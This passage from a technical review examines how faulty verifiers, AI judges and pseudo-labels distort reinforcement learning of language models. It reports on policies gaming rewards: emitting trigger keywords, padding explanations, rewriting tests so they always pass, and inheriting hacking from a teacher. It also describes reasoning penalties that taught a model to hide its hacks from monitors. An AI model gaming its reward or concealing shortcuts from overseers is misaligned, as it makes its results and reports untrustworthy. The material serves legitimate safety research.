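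A developer would struggle to use the conditional advantage for prediction, because calculating it requires trusted labels and, more importantly, knowing which phrase triggers the verifier's error. The phrases in these tests all initially appeared in 5–15% of answers, so even the "rare" ones were common enough to turn up in a modest audit. Much rarer triggers may be safer, at least for a while. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" trained as if the verifier had no fault.

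Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number. It initially accepted fewer wrong answers than a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed every estimate in the same direction.

Training improved a lot when the fault was less reliable. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy ignored the keyword. This makes sense if the policy can learn the real task, because a wrong answer that passes 80% of the time earns less reward on average than an honest answer that is right 86% of the time. On a task where the policy is right only 30% of the time, a trigger that works half the time could still earn more reward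 than honest answers.

The overall pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Occasional steps with an exact verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tried occasionally switching to the exact verifier. For the faults that caused plateaus, using it for one step in ten was enough to restart learning, and the curves then looked like ordinary delays. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the exact verifier every second step. With 256 answers per step, that is 64,000 exact grades in a 500-step run, compared with 12,800 for one step in ten.

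The exact steps usually didn't remove the trigger. The false positive rate still rose to nearly 100%, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Once every answer contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives them all the same score, so the policy learns only from the exact steps. "Certainly" is easy to include in a correct answer, but fake code with an invented result is not. Until every answer contains the trigger, each faulty step undoes some of what the policy learned from the last exact step.

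A policy trained this way can be accurate and still have a habit it learned from the faulty verifier. If the developer later drops the exact steps because accuracy looks good, that habit still guarantees a full reward, and the reward does not prevent the arithmetic from getting worse again.

### Verifiers that nobody broke on purpose

The studies that Gupta and Joshi collected suggest that natural flaws in a reward signal can be as bad as ones researchers plant, if the policy finds them, though planted flaws may be easier to exploit. One judge wrongly rewarded phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the policy had settled on within about 170 steps. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with AI judges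 that predicted the test results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each judge and did not identify what, if anything, the policy was exploiting.

Other natural errors do little damage. Some test suites for Python problems pass wrong programs, but a policy trained on them for 800 steps didn't learn to produce more of those programs. The faulty tests raised its training reward by 8.4 points and changed its accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Each gap in a test suite belongs to one problem, so a trick that exploits it earns no reward on other problems, whereas a keyword works on every prompt.

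Wrong answer keys lie somewhere in between. Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports the experiments in which keys copied the model's own mistakes and the forward correction failed. Gupta and Joshi point out that it tested different errors from the paper by Plesner and colleagues, whose title seems to contradict it. Plesner and colleagues mostly flipped rewards at random, and the flips cancelled out over time, whereas Zhu and Kang's keys rewarded the same mistake every time a question came up. The average loss over five mathematics tests grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%, with no sudden collapse, because no single behaviour earned the false reward on every question.

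Whether a flaw is exploitable also depends on the policy. In one study, six models first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The others hacked little or not at all. An unchanged verifier that was safe for last year's model could therefore fail with a new one. Gupta and Joshi could not say how common this is, because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

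### Auditing a verifier before training

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurement that might identify dangerous verifiers if the error rate can't. They used a setting where a program can grade explanations exactly. Their policies explained decisions to allow or block an AI agent's action. A fixed set of rules made each decision from ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a given decision.

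The exact reward is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features that the explanation cites). If three features determine a decision, an explanation that cites only those three scores 1. One that also cites five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. Before training, they ran an audit that needs no policy at all. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded, partial and wrong ones, and measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations (a tie counts as half). The true reward started at 0.731, and where there were two runs the table gives both:

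| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards the right decision, ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
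| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Can't tell similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated rule set | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Claude Haiku reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy hacked the third verifier most clearly. This verifier rewards an explanation when the features it cites are enough to settle the decision. Citing extra features never lowers that score, so the policy cited more than it needed. In the first run, the verifier's score on held-out decisions reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier failed the same way. In both cases, the explanations didn't get longer in words, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

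The verifier that ignored the reasons failed because almost every answer had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 updates carried no signal. Misreading features at random did more damage than you would expect from the error rate, because a verifier that misreads each of ten features 15% of the time misreads at least one in 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The last three verifiers gave wrong scores but ranked explanations nearly correctly, and they did little or no harm.

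The Claude judge was a useful test of the audit. It scored early explanations at 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to hack it. But the audit found that the judge's rankings were mostly right and its scores slightly too harsh on average. The single training run with this judge ended level with the exact verifier.

Across the first set of runs, the loss of true reward compared with exact training was roughly

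loss ≈ k × selection error × share of updates that carry a signal

with k = 1.81 for *optimistic* verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first padded run, 82 of 150 updates carried a signal, so the formula gives about 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55 = 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. This close match is not a successful prediction, because Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula after these runs.

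They then repeated the work in different software, with two models and eight configurations. The verifier that rewarded padding lowered true reward in all ten repeat runs, by more than twice the standard error in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error. But the losses were only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the first set, and k fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Adapter size and numerical precision didn't explain the difference, but the policy's initial ability did matter. Giving the weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini, more initial training raised its loss from 0.02 to 0.09, so a policy may have to be fairly competent before it can exploit a flaw.

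These results all come from small models on one kind of task. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on 14 real access policies instead, the task was so easy that most updates carried no signal, and the researchers couldn't measure any damage.

The audit's success seems at odds with Egashira and colleagues' finding that measurements at the start of training couldn't predict the outcome. The difference probably comes from who chose the test cases. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in the audit, and the policy then learned to pad. An audit of the "python" verifier that used ordinary right and wrong answers would have found almost no selection error. It could have caught the flaw only if someone had thought to include fake code. A low selection error is good evidence that the signal doesn't reward the exploits in the test set, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't reward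 others the policy might discover.

### When a penalty hides the fault

Developers often look for exploits by reading the policy's written reasoning, where models sometimes write that they are taking a shortcut. This works only if training doesn't teach the model to leave such statements out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

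If training penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt earns a reward of 1 in 40% of cases, a shortcut always earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.5. The expected reward is then 0.4 for the honest attempt, 0.5 for the shortcut if the policy mentions it, and 1 if it doesn't, so the penalty gives the policy an incentive to stop mentioning the shortcut but not to stop using it.

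By the end of training in Google's run, solutions showed 26% more signs of reward hacking, but words associated with hacking had become 61% less common in the reasoning. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement. The share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, silent ones rose from 11 to about 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80.

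This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure is the likely cause, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

A penalty may lead a model's reasoning to misrepresent its hacking even if the penalty doesn't target hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a KL penalty led open models to hack while their reasoning claimed to be solving the problem properly. The starting model rarely writes about cheating, so a penalty for departing from it could discourage honest descriptions of a hack, while a strong enough reward would still outweigh the penalty on the hack itself. If that is the reason, applying the KL penalty only to the final answer might keep the reasoning more honest,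 but it could also let the reasoning drift in other ways.

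## How errors pass from one model's labels into the next model

Developers often train new models on answers that older models wrote, so a policy's mistakes can pass to later models. Suppose a reward model learns from a judge that approves any answer containing a certain keyword, and a policy trains against that reward model for 50 updates. The next model then learns to imitate the policy's answers that the judge approves.

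The reward model dilutes the judge's random errors but copies the keyword rule, which the policy then amplifies. The judge's selection amplifies it a little more by discarding a fifth of the ordinary right answers and none of the keyword answers. The next model copies the resulting mixture and starts the cycle again. This is how common wrong answers with the keyword become:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After 50 updates | Among answers the judge approves |
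|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Second model | 3.3% | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Third model | 10.4% | 23.9% | 28.2% |

The first policy is right 95.7% of the time, so its developer has little reason to inspect the data that passes from it to the next model. The third policy is right only 76% of the time. If an exact check, rather than the judge, selected the examples, it would remove all the keyword answers, and each new model would start without the habit of giving them.

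### Confident mistakes in self-training

In *self-training*, a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* to supplement a limited set of preference labels. They trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, used it to label the others, and kept only the pseudo-labels to which it gave a probability of at least 80%. They then trained it on the original and kept pairs together. They did this three times, relabelling every pair in each round so that earlier mistakes could be corrected.

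These are the average accuracies on RewardBench:

| | Trusted labels used | Those labels alone | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama, which started with a sixteenth of the labels. It also improved the next model. A small policy trained with DPO on Gemma's labels after self-training scored 2.29 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, compared with 1.76 when the labels came from the reward model before self-training.

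The 80% threshold removes mistakes only if the model is unsure about them. Suppose a reward model labels 10,000 pairs. In 1,000 of them the longer answer is worse, and the model picks it with 90% confidence. It makes another 2,700 mistakes on the other 9,000 pairs, but it is confident about only 3,000 of those pairs, and 150 of these labels are wrong:

| | All pseudo-labels | Above the threshold |
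|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong because of length | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 2,700 | 150 |

The filter lowers the error rate from 37% to 29%, but length now accounts for 87% of the errors instead of 27%. The method also converts 90% confidence into a label that simply marks one answer as better. After training on these labels, the model would probably rate long answers higher with even more confidence, and the same mistakes would pass the filter in the next round.

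He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor pseudo-labels could spread errors, but expect the threshold to limit this substantially. Gemma's confidence matched its accuracy better after three rounds, so confident mistakes can't have dominated in that case. But that result is an average, and a model can be well calibrated overall while badly misjudging one kind of answer.

PairRM, a small reward model that the team trained on pseudo-labels alone, may have picked up errors from those labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on Chat Hard, a category that tends to favour simpler answers, fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. The pseudo-labels may have strengthened a preference for long answers. The data could also be responsible, since Gemma scored only 37.5% on Chat Hard even with every trusted label, and the team did not train PairRM on true labels for comparison.

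### Rewarding the majority answer

A policy can also label its own answers during reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 answers to each problem and took the most common result as the pseudo-label. They then trained the model with GRPO on 32 of the answers, giving a reward of 1 to those that matched the label. They trained on the problems from each test without using the solutions.

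Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 result was close to that of training on the true answers. The trained model was also more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote, which one might expect to be the limit.

Some of this improvement may come from memorization. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, this model can reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

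At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. The difference arises because wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 5 and the model's ten answers are 7, 7, 5 and seven other numbers. The pseudo-label is 7, which is wrong. The two 7s wrongly earn 1 and the 5 wrongly earns 0, but the other seven answers earn 0, as they should. So 70% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. In general, if *m* is the share of answers that match a wrong label and *c* the share that are right,

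share of correct rewards = 1 − m − c

When a label is right, every reward based on it is right. Since only 37% of the labels but 92% of all rewards were correct, about 87% of the rewards on the mislabeled problems must have been correct. This fits Zuo and colleagues' finding that the base model's answers were scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of them.

This high reward accuracy is a misleading measure, although Zuo and colleagues consider it a large part of why the method works. A verifier that rejected everything would be right about 87% of this model's answers but give it no training signal. In the ten-answer example, the two 7s each get an advantage of +2.0, while the right answer gets −0.5, the same as the scattered wrong answers. The false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 2/9, so *J* is −0.22 and training favours the wrong answer.

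*J* is negative on every problem where the majority is wrong and 1 on every problem where it is right. The overall improvement must therefore come from problems where the majority is right, from what the model learns on those problems and applies to others, and from majorities that change during training.

Drawing more samples helps correct a wrong majority label only when the model's most probable answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where the most probable answer is wrong from cases where a small sample misses the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time. The wrong answer wins the vote about a third of the time with 64 samples, but only about 3% of the time with 1,000. If the two probabilities are reversed, extra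 samples make the wrong label almost certain.

### Why the reward keeps rising as accuracy falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where majority-vote training leads. With a KL penalty of weight β, fully optimizing one round of rewards multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If *p* is its probability, the new probability is

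p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, successive updates raise an answer's probability from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real updates are smaller than the formula gives, but if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the policy ends up giving that answer every time, whether or not it is right.

Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers. At first, this worked as well as rewards based on the correct answers, or better. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, but nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

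The reward can keep rising because it measures agreement. As the policy settles on one answer per problem, nearly all its answers match the label and earn 1. The answers also lose the scatter that made 92% of the rewards correct. Once all the answers to a problem are the same wrong number, every reward for that problem is wrong, so reward accuracy falls towards label accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps in one of these runs. They cite another study in which the accuracy of the policy's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose.

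He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. In two others its answer changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. But training on single problems where the model's preferred answer was mostly wrong still led it to solve two other problems it had failed before, so an error on one problem doesn't always spread to others. They found this kind of training safer on small sets of problems, which may be why it worked so well on the 30 questions of AIME.

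Average accuracy can hold steady while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, but its most common answer to the second is wrong. Training may move these rates to 100% and 0%. The average stays at 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem however often it tries. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that across three models, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable in this way and only 0.7% became newly solvable, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

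The method in that paper tracks how many answers match the majority answer and how often the majority answer has changed recently. Neither statistic requires trusted labels, but neither can be used to tell whether a stable majority is right.

### Anchoring the process with a tenth of the labels

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that an obvious remedy, training on trusted answers for some problems and majority rewards for the rest, did no better than training on the trusted labels alone. Its method, TraPO, therefore tries to identify the unlabelled problems whose majority answers are reliable.

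TraPO first trains on labelled problems only. On each pass through the data, it records how often the policy solves each labelled problem and how often its answers to each unlabelled problem match the majority answer. Over successive passes, these rates form a curve for each problem. An unlabelled problem enters training if its curve is among those most similar to the average labelled curve, or if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. The idea is that if skills from the labelled problems transfer to an unlabelled one, agreement among its answers should grow much as accuracy does on the labelled problems.

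The similarity measure compares the curves' shape, not their scale. If the labelled average goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, a curve of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 has a similarity of exactly 1, and a curve of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 has a similarity of 0.71. A wrong answer that steadily becomes more common would also have a rising curve, so TraPO can accept some wrong majority answers.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages over six mathematics tests were:

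| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 with majority labels | 38.2% |
| 1,000 trusted | 39.4% |
| 1,000 trusted + 3,000 majority, no selection | 39.2% |
| 1,000 trusted + 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 trusted | 43.1% |
| 4,000 trusted + 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 trusted | 45.5% |

TraPO matched full supervision with about 9% of the labels. Its abstract says that it beat full supervision on every benchmark, but it scored lower on AIME 2024 and AMC. Full supervision was also not a very demanding target, since adding 41,000 trusted labels to the first 4,000 raised the score by only 2.4 points. It is more informative to compare TraPO with training on the 4,000 trusted labels alone, where adding the unlabelled problems raised the score by 2.5 points.

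Selection mattered more when the unlabelled problems came from other subjects. Training on 1,000 mathematics problems with trusted labels gave a score of 39.4% on the mathematics tests. Adding 1,000 unlabelled problems from outside mathematics lowered the score to 35.2% with the simple mixture but raised it to 41.0% with TraPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving.

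Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on TraPO, proposed a replacement in *GeoMin*. They calculated that 81.8% of the pseudo-labels TraPO selected were right, but that it selected only 12.3% of the reliable ones. Even when a problem's majority answer is right, its curve often fluctuates, which leads TraPO to discard the problem.

GeoMin scores unlabelled problems using the model's internal activations. At each layer, it uses only the direction of the activation at an answer's last token. The labelled problems show which directions are typical of right answers and which of wrong ones. An unlabelled problem gets a high score if the activations for the majority answers point in directions typical of right answers and those for the other answers point in directions typical of wrong ones. GeoMin then divides the scores into a high and a low group and trains on the problems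 that probably belong to the high group.

The two directions are hard to separate in an untrained base model. GeoMin therefore starts with a stage of training on labelled problems only, which gives three times the usual weight to problems where right and wrong answers look alike. With Qwen3-8B-Base and trusted labels for 10% of the problems, the results were:

| Method | Average on six mathematics tests |
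|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 42.7% |
| 10% trusted, majority labels for the rest | 43.2% |
| 10% trusted, TraPO | 43.8% |
| 10% trusted, GeoMin | 47.9% |
| 100% trusted | 46.7% |

GeoMin selected 88.5% of the reliable pseudo-labels, and 89.5% of the pseudo-labels it selected were correct. It still scored 44.2% with trusted labels for only 1% of the problems.

Removing the stage that uses unlabelled data lowered the average by only 1.7 points, to about 46.2%, nearly as good as full supervision. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra weight on difficult labelled problems, which the fully supervised baseline apparently lacked, rather than from the unlabelled data. The remaining errors may also be hard to remove, because the model's activations for the wrong labels that pass resemble those for right answers.

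### Checking the majority with a proof

A trusted check can also test the majority answer itself. *JURY-RL* rewards the majority answer only if it is proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Gupta and Joshi report that this method matched training on the true answers for three models. In one case, the average over nine benchmarks was 35.40 with proofs and 35.56 with true answers.

Most of the remaining errors come from translating the problem into a formal statement. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes that statement, but a model does the translation and can get it wrong. Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for the pipeline, so about one in six accepted answers is wrong. These mistakes may be less harmful than wrong majority votes if they are less correlated with the answers the policy already tends to give.

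Much weaker checks can help if they don't decide the outcome alone. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a tool-based verifier was right about only 25–39% of the answers it accepted. Using its verdicts to give some votes more weight beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made results worse. Getting trusted answers for a fifth of the problems also prevented collapse in one study, provided the researchers chose the right problems.

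### Hacking inherited from a teacher

Training a model on another model's answers is called *distillation*. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how distillation can pass on reward hacking. In its task, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

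The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions. It sometimes cheated, without being asked, when it could not find an honest answer. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept only the solutions with a proxy reward of 1. This removed roughly 400 failed attempts but no successful hacks, which earn that reward by definition. Of the 15,599 solutions left, 1.2%, or about 190, were hacks.

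They trained six models on these solutions, all of which had learned the task honestly when trained with reinforcement learning alone. After distillation, the models still almost never hacked, so a check at that point would have found little wrong. Reinforcement learning with the proxy reward then raised the hacking rates of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, to peaks of 80–90%, as hacks replaced honest solutions. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

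The smaller models' resistance had limits. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks in a fixed total of 2,000 examples. Llama 3.2 3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it got there sooner with a larger share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at about half with the larger ones.

The hacking also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model mostly cheated by writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into its code. An AI monitor judged which solutions cheated, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

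Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward to filter hacks out of the distillation data, which made a large difference. When they repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B with the same faulty test, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried. This filter requires an exact check of every example, but only once, before training. It would not be enough for every model, since two of the eight they tested learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

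If the hacks are already in the data, penalizing detected hacks during reinforcement learning can still help. This kept the hacking rate below 20% and let honest performance recover. In this task, a developer can detect hacking without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the model has changed anything it shouldn't. Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced hacking, but the stricter version of the instruction drove the true reward to zero.

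Contaminated examples can even help to prevent hacking if training uses them differently. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with a set of demonstrations in which 10% were hacks. Training on the proxy reward alone quickly led to hacking. Adding a learned adversarial reward, which encourages the policy to resemble the demonstrations, kept hacking minimal and brought accuracy close to that of training on the true reward. Most of the demonstrations were honest, so a policy that usually hacked would not have resembled them. If most had been hacks, the same reward would probably have encouraged hacking.

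## Where to spend trusted labels during training

If a developer can check every training example exactly, one pass before training may be enough to keep hacks out of the data. But when the checks come from a physician who can grade only a few hundred answers, the developer has to decide how to use each grade and when to ask for it.

### Four uses for one label

Suppose the physician marks an answer about a drug dose as wrong. The developer can train on that verdict directly. They can compare it with the AI judge's verdict and use the difference to correct the judge's other grades, as Xia and colleagues do in their debiased losses. They can use it to choose among checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and so decide when training should have stopped. Or they can keep it for an audit to estimate how good the model is and whether it has learned to fool the judge.

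Extra labels stop helping at different points for different uses. Zhu and colleagues used labels to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. On most of their datasets, the benefit levelled off at about 30 labels per class, or about 200 labelled sentences when the task was finding names in text. Any labels beyond that would probably do more good as training data. Halving the error of a correction takes four times as many labels. Mallen and Belrose found that the value of training on a label depends on the overall budget. The number of labels an audit needs depends on how small a problem the developer needs to detect.

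A trusted label can both test a grader and help train it, as long as the test comes first. Training a grader on a label and then testing it on the same label is the double-dipping that weakened DeDPO's correction.

### How selection wears out a check

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a grader, each right 70% of the time, and tests them on the same 100 trusted labels. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 79%, but it would score near 70% on a fresh set of labels. The best score overstates true accuracy by about 5 points with five versions and by more than 11 with 100. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the overstatement is usually smaller, but it still grows with every version the developer tries.

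Selection leaks much less information about the labels than training does. Choosing one of 20 versions conveys at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, while training on 100 yes/no labels can convey up to 100 bits. But the leaks add up. The Claude agents that could submit predictions for scoring without limit used the scores to work out some individual test labels.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) applies this distinction to tests of whether a whole model is aligned. In its example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer keeps the test out of training and discards every model that fails, half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and a tiny change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, that share is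 probably only about 10%.

Holding the test back is expensive, since only 18% of models pass and each success takes between five and six training runs on average. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that training on a test may also make aligned models more common. Bayes' rule covers both effects:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (aligned models' pass rate / misaligned models' pass rate)

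Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but half of the misaligned models now pass, along with 90% of the aligned ones. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then (40/60) × (90/50) = 1.2, a probability of 55%, and it takes only about 1.5 runs to get a pass. If the share of aligned models rises only to 20%, the probability is 31%. Nobody knows which case is more realistic. According to the reply, separate attempts are also probably not independent, because the same community comes up with all the ideas, so several failures in a row would suggest that the next attempt will fail too.

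A developer with a cheap judge and a few trusted labels can use them for different purposes. The judge can supply the training signal, while the developer keeps some of the trusted labels out of both training and selection.

### Refreshing a proxy reward

A final audit may come too late, because a policy that has learned to fool its grader is hard to repair. Ye and Benton therefore spread their expert grades over the whole run. In their basic loop, the policy trains against a cheap grader until the scores it gets from the expert begin to fall. The developer then collects expert feedback on the policy's current answers, uses it to update the grader, and resumes training.

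Their policies wrote short stories on 500 suggested topics and research plans for about 300 real project proposals. The Claude model that played the expert wrote a critique of each answer and then scored it out of 100. Training directly on those scores used on the order of 100,000 expert grades and raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. These gains define the gap that the cheaper methods try to close:

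| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Updated by fine-tuning | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Using a model as the expert made it possible to measure the "true" reward throughout training. But it may make the results too optimistic, especially for research plans, where the policy, grader and expert were all Claude models. A human expert's standards might be harder for a language model to learn.

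For the prompt updates, the expert model wrote grading rubrics after studying ten graded answers. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics for stories and ten for research plans, then kept the three that agreed best with the expert. Measuring agreement took 800 expert grades for stories and 960 for plans, and each check for over-optimization took another 100. Nearly all the expert grades therefore went to checking rather than to teaching the grader. Later rounds of rubrics added little, and for plans the rubrics did no better than the original prompt.

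Fine-tuning needs many more labels for teaching. The story grader started with 3,000 to 20,000 expert critiques and got half as many again at each refresh. Training it on only a few critiques made it agree with the expert less than before. However, the fine-tuned graders were robust enough that Ye and Benton could refresh them at fixed intervals, every 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall. This avoided most of the checking.

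The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader trained only to predict scores, on as many answers as the largest fine-tuning run used, led to over-optimization within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained on critiques without seeing the scores did as well as one trained on both. Unlike a score, a critique explains what is wrong with a story. But the score-only grader also gave its score without writing out any reasoning first, which may account for some of the difference.

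Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse. In the story setting, graders with updated prompts usually agreed less with the expert on an over-optimized policy's answers than the original graders had on the starting model's. Training a new policy from scratch worked better. Fine-tuned graders from the second and third rounds then closed the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had been fine-tuned only on the starting model's answers, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the starting model's, so an audit before training would have missed the difference. Labels on an over-optimized policy's answers can therefore still be worth collecting, because they train the grader on mistakes that the next policy would otherwise learn.

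This is an advantage over occasional training steps with an exact verifier, which leave the faulty verifier unchanged. But Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

### Choosing which answers to label

A developer who updates a grader also has to choose which answers to send to the expert. Sending those the noisy signal probably gets wrong seems better than choosing at random, and several teams report large gains from doing so.

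Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied a policy that trains on its own majority answers while the developer buys the true answers to 20% of the problems. They call this setting RLAVR, reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards. To decide what a true answer is worth, they compare the eight advantages in a group under the true label with those under the majority label, and take the distance between the two lists:

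value = √(sum of squared differences in advantage)

Suppose four of eight answers agree on a wrong number, two are right and two are wrong in other ways. The majority label gives the first four answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The true label gives the two right answers +1.73 and the rest −0.58. The distance between these two sets of advantages is 5.0, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight answers is right, the true label makes every advantage zero, which prevents a harmful update but can't reinforce a right answer. The distance is then 2.8. If the majority is right, the true label leaves the advantages unchanged, so the distance is zero and the label adds nothing.

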